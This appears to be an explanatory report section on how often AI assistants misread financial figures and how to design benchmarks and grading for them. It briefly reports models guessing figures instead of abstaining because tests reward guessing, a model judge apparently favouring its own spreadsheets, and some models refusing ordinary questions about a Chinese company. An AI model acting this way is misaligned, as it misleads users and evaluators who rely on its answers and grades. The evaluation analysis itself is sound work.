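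The faulty formula was meant to measure relative changes in rates, but it divided the difference between the new and old rates by their sum instead of their average. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the correct calculation is 1/2.5, or 40%, while the spreadsheet's is 1/5, or 20%. This halved every change, so the portfolio looked less volatile than it was. Managers stopped the trading in March 2012, but the bank spent the rest of the year dealing with the consequences. The 6 billion is the loss on the whole position, not the cost of the formula. The case shows that a believable wrong number can weaken a control on risk, and that people make such errors without AI.

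The third case involves AI but no misread figures. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report on the IT system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that it contained references to academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that staff had used AI tools shortly before delivery to format citations and shorten a summary of a court case. It said they had reviewed the output of its in-house tool but corrected only some of the errors. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

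Deloitte refunded 97,587 Australian dollars, about 22% of its 440,000-dollar fee for the report, according to an Australian Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour* (2025), which cites the Department of Finance's evidence to a Senate committee. The employment department, which had commissioned the report, said the report's recommendations had not changed. It replaced the report in October 2025 and corrected it again in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The refund is a financial loss that followed from AI errors, but it reflects poor work and damaged trust rather than a decision based on a wrong number.

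### Few traced losses in 2025 and 2026

Public cases from 2025 and 2026 of an AI system causing a financial loss by misreading a table are hard to find. Such losses may be rare, or firms may catch most errors in time. But firms have little reason to publicise their mistakes, and an investor who loses money may never learn that a figure was wrong.

The Macabacus survey suggests that many errors go unrecorded. According to Randall, 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of these, 46% chose "probably, but no one noticed". The survey did not confirm that these errors occurred or trace any losses. Macabacus also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its customers might pay for better checks.

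Company filings are another place to look for evidence. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies. They searched each company's filings from the 12 months after an incident for any mention of it or its legal consequences. They say nobody had previously measured whether companies disclose such incidents to investors in their filings. The incidents cover many kinds of harm, so even full disclosure would reveal little about misread tables.

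### The cost of people, checking and delay

People misread tables too, so the losses described above do not justify leaving every table to them. While correcting Bing, Brereton wrote that Gap's merchandise margin had fallen by 4.8 points after adjustment. That was the reported fall, and the adjusted fall was 3.7 points, the figure Bing had given. A fair comparison is between the assistant and the person who would otherwise do the work.

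AI may do better than professionals at some financial tasks. Roberts (2026) found in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* that a system from the startup Samaya beat Wall Street analysts' earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. But forecasting is a different skill from reading a table, and a system that forecasts well can still copy a figure from the wrong cell.

Many lookups also have low stakes. Someone preparing for a first meeting with the invented company may only want to know whether its revenue is closer to $1 billion or $10 billion. An answer of $1,220 million instead of $1,250 million is off by the same $30 million as in the false breach, but it would not affect the meeting. If the user later decides to invest, they will have to read the accounts anyway.

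Checking and waiting also cost money. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents said they spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before sending them to a client. If an assistant abstains too often, an analyst has to do the work, and a lender that receives no ratio before a deadline may have to delay a loan to a sound company. Comparing two cells with the original table takes a minute and is clearly worthwhile for a covenant test, but checking every figure in a background note this way could cost more than the errors it prevents.

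## How does testing a financial assistant differ from testing a general chatbot?

Developers usually test chatbots to find out which one is better overall. A bank that wants an assistant to answer questions about company accounts needs to know how often the assistant will give a wrong figure, and whether it will decline to answer when it has no figure to give. A model can lead the general rankings without having been tested for either.

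### How developers judge general chatbots

General chatbots are often tested by preference vote. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking, which Spörer used to help choose models for his tests on annual reports. But a vote only records which answer a user liked, and few users would open a 10-K to check whether EBITDA was $210 million or $180 million. They may even prefer the wrong answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training models often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

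Another method is to give the model an exam and score it by the share of questions it answers correctly. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has questions that experts wrote to be as hard as possible. These exams test knowledge and reasoning, which both help with accounts, but not whether a model can find the right cell in a document it has never seen.

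Factuality tests come closer to testing a financial assistant. OpenAI's SimpleQA asks short questions with a single answer, such as a name or a date, and gives the model no document. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates a model that declines from one that guesses wrong. HalluLens checks answers against what a model could have learned in training. It also asks about things that do not exist, to see whether the model declines.

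Tests of general chatbots mostly measure what a model remembers, often by checking its answers against Wikipedia, but a financial assistant shouldn't take financial figures from memory. According to Zhang and colleagues, most tests that do supply a document use general prose and ask for simple lookups.

### What a financial test must add

The invented company from the earlier sections had EBITDA of $210 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2024. It lost $12 million on disposals in 2025, and its table does not include the interest it paid. A test of a financial assistant should fail each of the following answers.

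| What to check | An answer that should fail |
|---|---|
| Value | EBITDA of 213 million |
| Unit and scale | EBITDA of 210 thousand dollars |
| Sign | A gain of 12 million on disposals |
| Period | 180 million as EBITDA for 2025 |
| Source | 210 million, citing a page that does not contain it |
| Abstention | Interest of 42 million |
| Consistency | 210 million on one try and 175 million on the next |

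An answer needs a source even when the figure is right. A reader who gets "210 million" with no reference has to find the table before relying on the number, which is most of the work the assistant was supposed to save. The grader has to open the cited page and confirm that it shows that figure for that item and period, not just count citations, because a model can cite a real page for a wrong figure.

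A test of abstention needs both questions that the documents can answer and questions that they cannot. If every question were unanswerable, an assistant that declined them all would get full marks. FAITH leaves out unanswerable questions, so it does not measure refusals. The Korean test K-FinHallu includes both kinds of question.

A test should also weigh errors by their consequences. In the earlier loan example, where debt had to stay below 3.5 times EBITDA, two errors of the same size had different consequences. For each question, a lender could record both whether the figure was right and whether it put the company on the wrong side of the limit. The second measure depends on the loan, so a general benchmark can't provide it.

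### When do two numbers match?

A grader needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the answer key. Requiring identical text is too strict, since "0.21 billion dollars" and "$210 million" are the same amount. The table shows three looser rules, each applied after the grader converts the answer to dollars. In the table, the answer key is $210 million.

| Answer | Exact value | Within 2% | Within 2%, ignoring factors of 1,000 |
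|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 billion | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 213 million | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 210 thousand | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 180 million | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Minus 210 million | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A tolerance of 2% around 210 million accepts anything from 205.8 million to 214.2 million. The answer of 213 million passes, although no rounding of 210 produces it. The same tolerance can accept a figure from the wrong column when values change little from year to year. The company's revenue was 1,250 million in 2025. If it had been 1,230 million in 2024, a model that read the wrong year would pass, because the figures differ by only 1.6%. Small differences can also change decisions. If EBITDA had been 203 million, the company would have met its loan condition with a ratio of 3.45, but the grader would accept 199 million, which gives a ratio of 3.52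 and wrongly indicates a breach.

A figure copied from one cell should count as correct only if it matches exactly. A tolerance makes more sense for calculated figures, because two careful people may round at different steps, but a fixed percentage is still a crude rule. If revenue grew by 13.64%, many analysts would write 14%. A 2% tolerance rejects that answer, which is 2.7% away from the key, yet accepts 13.4%, which is wrong. FAITH's rule of rounding both numbers to the coarser precision would accept 14% and reject 13.4%, though it can still accept very coarse answers.

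Ignoring scale is harder to justify, but it is reasonable in some cases. Some answer keys store 13.6% as 0.136, and a strict grader would fail every model that wrote the percentage. Wang therefore accepts an answer within 2% of the key, even if it must first be multiplied or divided by 100 or 1,000, but never one with the wrong sign. Most of the matches that needed rescaling were harmless differences between percentages and decimals. The doubtful ones, where the unit did matter, made up 0.9% to 1.4% of answers on one set of questions and 2.9% to 5.1% on another. They did not affect Wang's conclusions, which concern how to detect errors, but they would matter a great deal to a bank trying to show that its assistant is wrong less than 1% of the time.

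Graders can also ignore scale by accident. If the answer key reads "210" because the table is in millions, a program that compares bare numbers will accept "$210" and reject the correct "$210,000,000". The simplest fix is to state the answer format in the question, for example "in millions of dollars, to the nearest million", and require an exact match. This makes grading reliable but gives the model a hint about scale that a customer's question would not contain. A separate set of questions in ordinary wording can show how often the assistant gets the scale wrong without the hint.

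### A wrong period scores zero in FrontierFinance

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) is a test that applies several of these requirements to long tasks. In each of its 25 tasks, an AI agent must build a complete financial model, a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's results or values a deal. Professionals also completed ten of the tasks, which took them more than 18 hours each on average. A finance professional wrote the scoring rubrics, which have 5 to 11 categories and up to 140 criteria.

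The published example concerns a leveraged buyout, a purchase financed largely with debt, of the video game company Electronic Arts. The grader checks the filings and periods before awarding any points, and a spreadsheet scores zero if it uses the wrong filing or fiscal year, mixes periods, or confuses the company's fiscal year with the calendar year. The benchmark's description also lists spreadsheets that contain typed-in values but no formulas as unusable.

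A spreadsheet that passes can earn up to 50 points for its sources, up to 50 for the accuracy of its historical figures, and additional points for its calculations and layout.

| Historical figures | Points |
|---|---|
| All match the filings exactly | 50 |
| Immaterial slips, such as rounding, in minor items | 40 |
| Material errors in minor items, or many small slips | 20 |
| Material errors in core items such as revenue or net income | 10 |
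| Systematic errors that require extracting the data again | 0 |

An answer gets full marks for sources only if every reference names the type of document and the fiscal period. One imprecise label reduces the score from 50 to 20, and a fabricated number with no traceable origin can reduce it to zero. Krumdick and colleagues set the penalties by how much work a person would need to fix each error. This measure is sensible for a draft that a colleague will review, but it works poorly for an answer that goes straight to a customer, because an error in one cell may take seconds to fix and still do serious harm if nobody notices it.

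A spreadsheet that uses the wrong period gets a zero because every forecast starts from the historical figures. If those come from the wrong year, someone has to redo everything built on them. But this rule gives a careful spreadsheet with one wrong starting year the same score as an empty file. It is also hard to apply consistently, because the same rubric still gives 5 points out of 30 for a step that takes major balance-sheet items from the wrong year, so a grader has to decide which wrong periods deserve a zero.

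The published results don't make clear how the rule affected the averages. Red marks spreadsheets that failed the initial check, but the lowest score in the table of human grades is 35.3%. Either nothing failed or the averages leave out the zeros. A buyer would learn more from two separate numbers, the share of outputs that failed outright and the average quality of the rest.

### One good answer and consistent answers

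Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce 210 million on one try and 175 million on the next. A test that asks each question once will miss this. Suppose an assistant is right on 97% of single tries. If its errors fall at random, it will answer a given question correctly four times in a row only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will answer the other 97% correctly all four times. A bank could make the second assistant safer by finding and blocking the questions it fails on, but this wouldn't work for the first, which could get any question wrong.

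*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in November, using 544 prompts that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the researchers ran each one repeatedly on 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right across both the repeated tries and the related versions, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. These models could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency, not a lack of ability.

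The exam probably overstates the gap for ordinary easy questions, because each family was built from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. It also contains no financial documents. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. For finance, this result mainly raises concerns about scanned statements and charts.

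A bank can apply the same method to its own tables. It could ask for 2025 EBITDA several times, rephrase the question, and then swap the columns so that 2024 comes first. An assistant that takes the first number in the row would answer correctly until the swap. Even when the answers agree, the grader still has to compare each one with the key, because a model can misread a table the same way every time.

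### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

Suppose a test question is how much interest the invented company paid, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing 42 million can only help the score, because the guess has a small chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model does better by guessing, however unsure it is. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, and its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a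 hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on benchmarks that penalise abstention. In their view, adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not change this while the main benchmarks stay the same. Retrieval does not remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the argument further in the *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

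The proof identifies which answer earns the best expected score. It does not measure what share of a model's errors come from this incentive, and that share probably differs by type of error. The incentive explains the invented 42 million well but a misread column less well, because when a model takes 180 million from the wrong year, there may be no sign that anything is uncertain.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *c* points and "I don't know" earn 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

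*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, the test should set the break-even point at *p* = *t*. The penalty is then

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A 99% threshold gives a penalty of 0.99/0.01, or 99 points. A model that is 98% sure should then decline to answer, because its expected score from answering is 0.98 − 0.02 × 99, or −1. A model that is 99.5% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.995 − 0.005 × 99, or 0.5.

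The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two assistants face the same 1,000 questions, all of which have answers.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 970 | 899 |
| Wrong | 30 | 1 |
| Declined | 0 | 100 |
| Share of all questions right | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Score with a penalty of 99 | −2,000 | 800 |

Assistant A is more accurate than Assistant B but scores much lower under the penalty. B moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 2.4 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 71%. Most people who rely on a figure for a loan or a trade would want more certainty than that.

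The scheme is limited for finance because it treats all wrong answers alike, so an absurd "210 dollars" loses as many points as a believable 180 million. It also does not penalize abstention, though an analyst then has to do the work. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the task and the user. A bank testing one assistant for one purpose has a better chance of estimating that harm.

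The model must also be able to judge its own confidence. OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining helps only when the model recognises its uncertainty, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions with several stated confidence thresholds. If a model told to answer only above 99% confidence still gets 5% of its answers wrong, its abstentions offer much less protection than the threshold implies.

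### Can a model grade the answers?

A program can compare two numbers but cannot easily judge a paragraph or a spreadsheet, so researchers often use another language model as the grader. Krumdick and colleagues compared scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with those from human graders. When the model had only a general description of good work, the correlation was 0.20, out of a maximum of 1. With a detailed rubric, it rose to about 0.62. Trained human graders' scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's.

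Even with the rubric, the judge scored spreadsheets too highly. It gave those from GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, while human graders gave them 70.9% on the ten tasks they marked. The sets of tasks differ, but Krumdick and colleagues also found that the judge consistently overrated AI-generated work when they compared its scores with human grades. They saw signs that the judge, Sonnet 4.6, favoured its own spreadsheets, so they left that model out of part of their analysis.

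Spörer's results raise a similar concern. Claude Opus 4.6 judged most of the models in his tests, including itself, and it came first in accuracy, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This does not prove favouritism, and the judge compared each reply with a written answer, which leaves less room for taste than judging a spreadsheet does. A second judge from another company would still make the ranking easier to trust.

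The judge's instructions also determine what "correct" means. For the question about key financial figures, Spörer's judge accepts an answer that gives at least 60% of the figures in the answer key, including headline ones such as revenue and net income. That may be fair for a summary, but it would not suit a lender who needs one of the missing figures.

Model judges are not always consistent, even on plain numbers. Wang had GPT-5.4 mini re-grade 120 answers that a fixed rule had already marked. The model agreed with 90.0% of the rule's acceptances and 93.3% of its rejections. Most of the disagreements involved ambiguous conventions, and the model's verdicts on these changed from run to run. A program is the better choice where it can do the matching, because anyone can inspect its rule and reproduce the result.

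### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

The people who write answer keys also make mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. A model that answered all 99 correctly could score as little as 84%.

Answer keys for financial questions can also contain errors. Before the main test, Spörer ran several models on his questions and reviewed every answer that the judge marked wrong. Where the human annotator had made the mistake, he corrected the key. He revised 67 entries because they were incomplete and 15 because the report did not support them, together about 2.8% of the 2,967 questions. This method finds mistakes only where a model disagrees with the key, so an error that the annotator and all the models made would stay in the key.

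Errors in the answer key matter more as assistants improve. If they caused 28 of every 1,000 right answers to be marked wrong, a flawless assistant would appear to have an error rate of 2.8%. Under the 99-point penalty for wrong answers, it would score 972 − 28 × 99, or −1,800. Demonstrating an error rate below 1% therefore requires an answer key with an error rate far below 1%, which in practice means having people check every disputed answer against the filing.

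A test can also mislead if its published questions and answers end up in a model's training data, because the model may memorise the answers and score well without reading any table. Spörer kept his questions and answers private until publication, and Krumdick and colleagues based their tasks on recent financial information to make memorisation less likely.

Spörer also looked for signs of leakage. Across his twenty models, accuracy was 77.9% when retrieval had supplied enough of the report and 12.0% on the 575 questions where it had not. Models that had memorized the answers should have depended less on the retrieved text. Accuracy was also no higher on older reports, which have had more time to leak. The evidence is weaker for the four models he tested last, which scored 20% to 29% when retrieval failed. They may have been better at using partial information, but they also had the most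 recent training data and were graded by a different version of the judge, and Spörer could not tell which of these explained the higher scores.

Financial filings are public, so even if testers keep the questions secret, a model may know a large company's revenue from news articles. They can check for this by changing the figures in the table. If they replace 210 with 216 in a copy of the invented company's accounts and adjust the totals to match, an assistant that reads the table will answer 216 million, while one that relies on memory will still answer 210 million.

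## How often do current systems get financial figures wrong?

Published error rates on financial questions range from about 4% to more than half. The low rates come from tests like FAITH, in which the model already has the right table and must supply one number, and the high rates from tasks that would take a person hours. Most tests report accuracy, and the answers not counted as correct include omissions, refusals and disputed cases as well as wrong figures.

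### From FinanceBench to 2026

In 2023, Islam and colleagues published FinanceBench, a set of questions about full company reports. Older tests such as FinQA and TAT-QA supplied at most a few thousand tokens with each question, so models had little to search. Spörer reports that the best FinanceBench score was 19%, by OpenAI's GPT-4. That score appears to come from one set-up in which GPT-4 had to search for the relevant passages, so it probably understates how well the model could read a page it was given.

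Finance Agent, a series of tests from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, gives a rough idea of progress since then. In the tests, AI agents search the filings of US companies and answer the kinds of question that banks give to entry-level analysts. OpenAI's o3 led the first version, from 2025, with 48.3% accuracy, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By 4 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37% on a revised version, *Finance Agent v1.1*.

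Part of that rise may come from changes to the test. For the 2026 revision, finance experts checked the data, and Vals AI replaced the search tool and gave the grader clearer rules on rounding. Vals AI then wrote a harder version, on which the same Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.51%, a drop of 13 points. Scores from successive versions therefore can't safely be read as a single trend.

### Six questions about 495 annual reports

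Spörer's Financial Touchstone is closer to everyday lookups. The August 2026 update has 2,967 questions about 495 English-language annual reports from companies listed in 22 countries. Most of the reports cover 2021 to 2023. For each report, Spörer asked for the key financial metrics, the three standard cash flows, total revenue, revenue growth, the business segments and the company's legal form. Twenty models from ten companies answered the questions using the same retrieved passages.

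An answer counts as accurate if it states the required information correctly and completely. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, at 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.7% and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 83.5%. The table compares accuracy and hallucination rates for seven of the models and for the people who did the same task.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
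|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.5% | 0.13% |
| Human annotators | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 3 | 81.3% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 80.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 0.08% |
| Grok 4 | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Magistral | 70.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 4.5% |

The models' scores exclude the 575 questions for which retrieval did not supply enough of the report, so they measure how well a model reads passages that contain the answer, not how well the whole system works.

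Averages also hide large differences between questions. All 20 models correctly gave Toyota's legal form, which its report states clearly. Only 12 gave the right 2022 revenue for Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company that reports in crores (tens of millions). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 got it wrong, while three Chinese models, GLM 5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, got it right. Spörer suggests that Chinese models may have seen more Asian filings in training, but a single question is weak evidence for that.

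### How Gemini can be wrong so often and hallucinate so rarely

Gemini 2.5 Pro was inaccurate on 23.4% of the 2,392 questions for which retrieval worked, or about 560 of them. Its hallucination rate was 0.08%, or two answers, so nearly all of its failures were of kinds that Spörer does not count as hallucinations.

A model can fail a question without inventing a figure. It may misread the table and give last year's revenue as this year's. It may leave out part of the answer, for example by reporting a company's operating and investing cash flows but not its financing cash flow. It may also report that it cannot find a figure that is in the table it was given.

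Some of the failures are debatable. Only 2 of the 20 models gave the expected answer about Unilever's business segments in 2021. The answer key listed five areas in which Unilever planned to grow, such as skin care and plant-based foods. The retrieved text also named the three segments Unilever used in its reporting: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment, and Home Care. Spörer attributes the failures to confusion between these two ways of dividing up the business. But many analysts would also have answered with the three reporting segments, so the 18 failures may result more from an ambiguous question than from model error.

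The ranking at the top of the hallucination table is also fragile. Kimi's 0.13% corresponds to three hallucinated answers, one more than Gemini's. When Spörer included the questions with failed retrieval, Kimi moved ahead, with a rate of 0.13% (about four answers) compared with Gemini's 0.17% (about five).

### What the human baseline measures

The human accuracy of 82.8% and hallucination rate of 2.8% come from the first version of Financial Touchstone, published in 2025. For the update, two annotators independently answered the same 46 questions from the same reports, and disagreements were settled by a close reading of the relevant sections. Spörer found the results consistent with the earlier baseline and kept it. With only 46 questions, a score near 83% would fit a true accuracy from about 69% to 92%.

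The annotators worked full-time for several weeks, without time pressure and with instructions to check every answer against the source. Spörer therefore considers their accuracy an upper bound for people doing comparable work in the industry. But an analyst who has followed a company for years may be more accurate, despite working faster, because they know which segments it reports and where it puts its adjusted figures.

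People and models made some of the same mistakes. Annotators confused a division's figures with the whole company's, especially when a table appeared in a section about that division. They also missed headings and footnotes on a previous page. When asked for key metrics, some went straight to the financial statements and skipped the summary page, where the company had put the figures it considered most important.

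Three models scored above the human baseline, but the comparison favours them. The annotators had to find the right pages themselves, and failing to do so lowered their score, whereas the models' scores exclude failed searches. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 88.4% of the 2,392 questions with good retrieval and on 12% to 13% of the other 575, which works out at about 74% of the full set. The same calculation gives Kimi K2.6 between 71% and 73%. People were therefore about nine points ahead of the best model on the complete task.

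That lead depends on Spörer's deliberately simple search method, and a better method could eliminate it. The models compared also date from early 2026 or before, and several already have successors.

### Failed searches and failed reading

The twenty models made 59,340 attempts, of which 20,682 (about 35%) failed. Spörer attributes 48.9% of the failures to retrieval, 44.7% to the model's comprehension and 9.1% to hallucination. The shares total more than 100% because one answer can contain both a comprehension error and a hallucination.

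Better retrieval would prevent many errors but leave many others. The models averaged 77.9% accuracy when the retrieved passages were sufficient, against about 65% on all questions. If retrieval always worked, and the questions on which it now fails were no harder than the rest, average accuracy would rise by about 13 points. Switching from an average model to Claude Opus 4.6 without better retrieval would add about nine. This supports Spörer's view that improving retrieval offers more than changing the model, although retrieving ten passages instead of five did not improve results enough to justify the cost.

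Differences of a point or two between models mean little. When other language models re-graded a sample of 100 answers, they disagreed with the original verdicts 6% to 11% of the time. Kimi's lead over the human annotators, 0.7 points, is much smaller than that.

A few failures were refusals rather than reading errors. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Refusals like these made up 18 of the 23,736 answers from Chinese companies' models. Kimi refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own service but answered all of them through an intermediary, so a firm should test a model through the service it plans to use.

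### Analysts' questions

Loan contracts are harder to read than most annual reports, and they matter for the covenants described earlier because they often define EBITDA in their own way. On Vals AI's *CorpFin*, a test of questions about long credit agreements, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.19%, on 12 August 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were within two percentage points. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the test because it considers performance saturated. A plateau at 73% is odd for a test with clear answers. It could mean that no tested model can answer some of the questions, or that some of the expected answers are doubtful.

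Vals AI's *Finance Agent* page lists the standings for version 2, the harder successor to the test that o3 once led. The new version has 927 questions, of which 450 are secret and determine the published scores. Agents can search company filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator, and they have two hours per question. Each agent attempts the full set three times, and a jury of three language models grades the answers.

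Every question has a list of checks, some of which Vals AI calls dealbreakers. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero. Any other answer earns partial credit for the checks it passes. On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.44% and Muse Spark Open with 61.34%. Two months earlier the best score was 60.60%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide for buyers. The October scores are the final standings for version 2 of the benchmark, which Vals AI has since replaced with version 2.1.

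The best score under the stricter rule, which gives credit only if an answer passes every check, was 55.79%. (Another passage on the page gives 50.88%, probably for an earlier leader.) Neither the strict score nor the partial-credit score directly measures how often figures are wrong, because some checks cover insights that a skilled analyst would add without being asked. But since no answer can earn more than full credit, Gemini's partial-credit average of 65.40% means that at most 34.6% of its answers scored zero.

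The best score in each category falls steeply as the work becomes more complex.

| Category | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Gemini 4 Argon | 60.5% |
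| Comparables | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Muse Spark 1.2 | 34.5% |

General quantitative questions are the closest to reading a table, but they still take several steps. One example is calculating the difference between the number of days Home Depot and Lowe's hold their inventory. Comparables are valuations of similar companies, which an analyst has to adjust for items in the footnotes so that they are on the same basis. Precedents are the prices buyers paid in past takeovers, and they need similar adjustments.

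In a published answer about the health insurer Centene, the conclusion depended on which revenue figure the agent used. Insurers owe rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care, and the highest minimum that applied to Centene was 85%. In 2020 the company spent 86.3 billion dollars of its 100.1 billion in premiums on medical care, or 86.2%, so company-wide it was just above that minimum. Dividing by the nearby total for premium and service revenues, 103.8 billion, would have given 83.1% and the opposite conclusion. The agent chose the right denominator and passed every check.

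Cost and general reputation are weak predictors of these scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.88% at $8.35 per question, while the small model GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.85% at $0.10. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked 34th with 53.54%.

A system can also reach a correct final answer through faulty steps. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore built BigFinanceBench, a set of 928 research tasks in which the grader separately checks the steps behind each answer, including the choice of source, period and accounting definition. AllMind's guide cites Deep FinResearch Bench, in which professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point quality scale for complete research reports, compared with 2.31 for AI.

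### Building a financial model

The longest tasks come from Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*. An agent receives source files and a business scenario and must build a working spreadsheet like those investment banks use. Vals AI expects each task to take an expert at least five hours. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.94% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.71%. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark too, mainly to update the model that grades the work.

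The overall score averages the scores on two kinds of task. In the first, the agent fills in a template, and the grader compares each cell with an expert's version. Fable 5.1 scored 80.8% on these. In the second, the agent starts from an empty workbook and earns partial credit for its numbers, formulas and presentation. Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% on these, passing 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers.

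A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even when those cells contain the wrong values. In the earlier valuation of the invented company, entering the previous year's EBITDA would produce 740 million instead of 980 million, so the answer would fail the number check but still pass the formula check.

The 64% is not the share of figures that the agent copied correctly, because one wrong input can make many later numbers wrong. This may also explain why Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, where errors don't spread, but 70% on buyout models and on valuations based on future cash flows, which are long chains of linked calculations.

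The breakdown may also overstate the agents' performance. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 69% of the number checks, more than Fable 5.1, and did about as well on formulas and presentation. Yet its overall score for spreadsheets built from scratch was only 53.5%. The most likely explanation is that the breakdown leaves out spreadsheets that failed completely.

### Why the rates differ so widely

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took four of these tests in 2026, so its scores show how much depends on the task and the grading.

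| Test | What the model had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Touchstone | Answer from passages that contained the answer | 86.7% |
| Finance Agent v1.1 | Search filings and answer analysts' questions | 63.3% |
| Excel Modeling Benchmark | Build or complete a spreadsheet | 60.2% |
| Finance Agent v2 | Answer harder questions under stricter grading | 51.0% |

Much of the difference comes from the number of steps. Suppose a system gets each figure right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It will correctly answer only 82% of questions that need ten figures and 67% of those that need twenty. A system can therefore score low on a long task even if it rarely gets an individual figure wrong.

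Grading rules also explain some of the difference between reported error rates. Spörer's grader can accept a list of key metrics with some missing, while Vals AI gives no credit to an answer that fails a dealbreaker. Financial Touchstone excludes failed searches from its main scores, whereas an agent that opens the wrong filing in a Vals AI test is still graded on its answer. The spreadsheet score includes points for colours and number formats, so it can be higher than the share of numbers that are right.

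Tests like FAITH are the most relevant for a bank whose assistant answers questions about a single account statement, because the document is short and the system hardly needs to search. They are still only a rough guide, because they use company filings, which differ from bank statements. For an assistant that searches a library of annual reports, the relevant Financial Touchstone result is the 74% for the complete system, not the 88.4% for reading alone or the 0.08% for hallucination.

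An investment firm that wants to delegate research should look at the Finance Agent category closest to its own work, since the best scores range from 84.8% to 34.5% depending on the category. If the firm wants a finished valuation, the 64% score for numbers is more informative than the 76.67% overall score, because the price a buyer pays depends on the figure in the final cell, however well the formulas are linked.

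## Which system designs reduce wrong figures?

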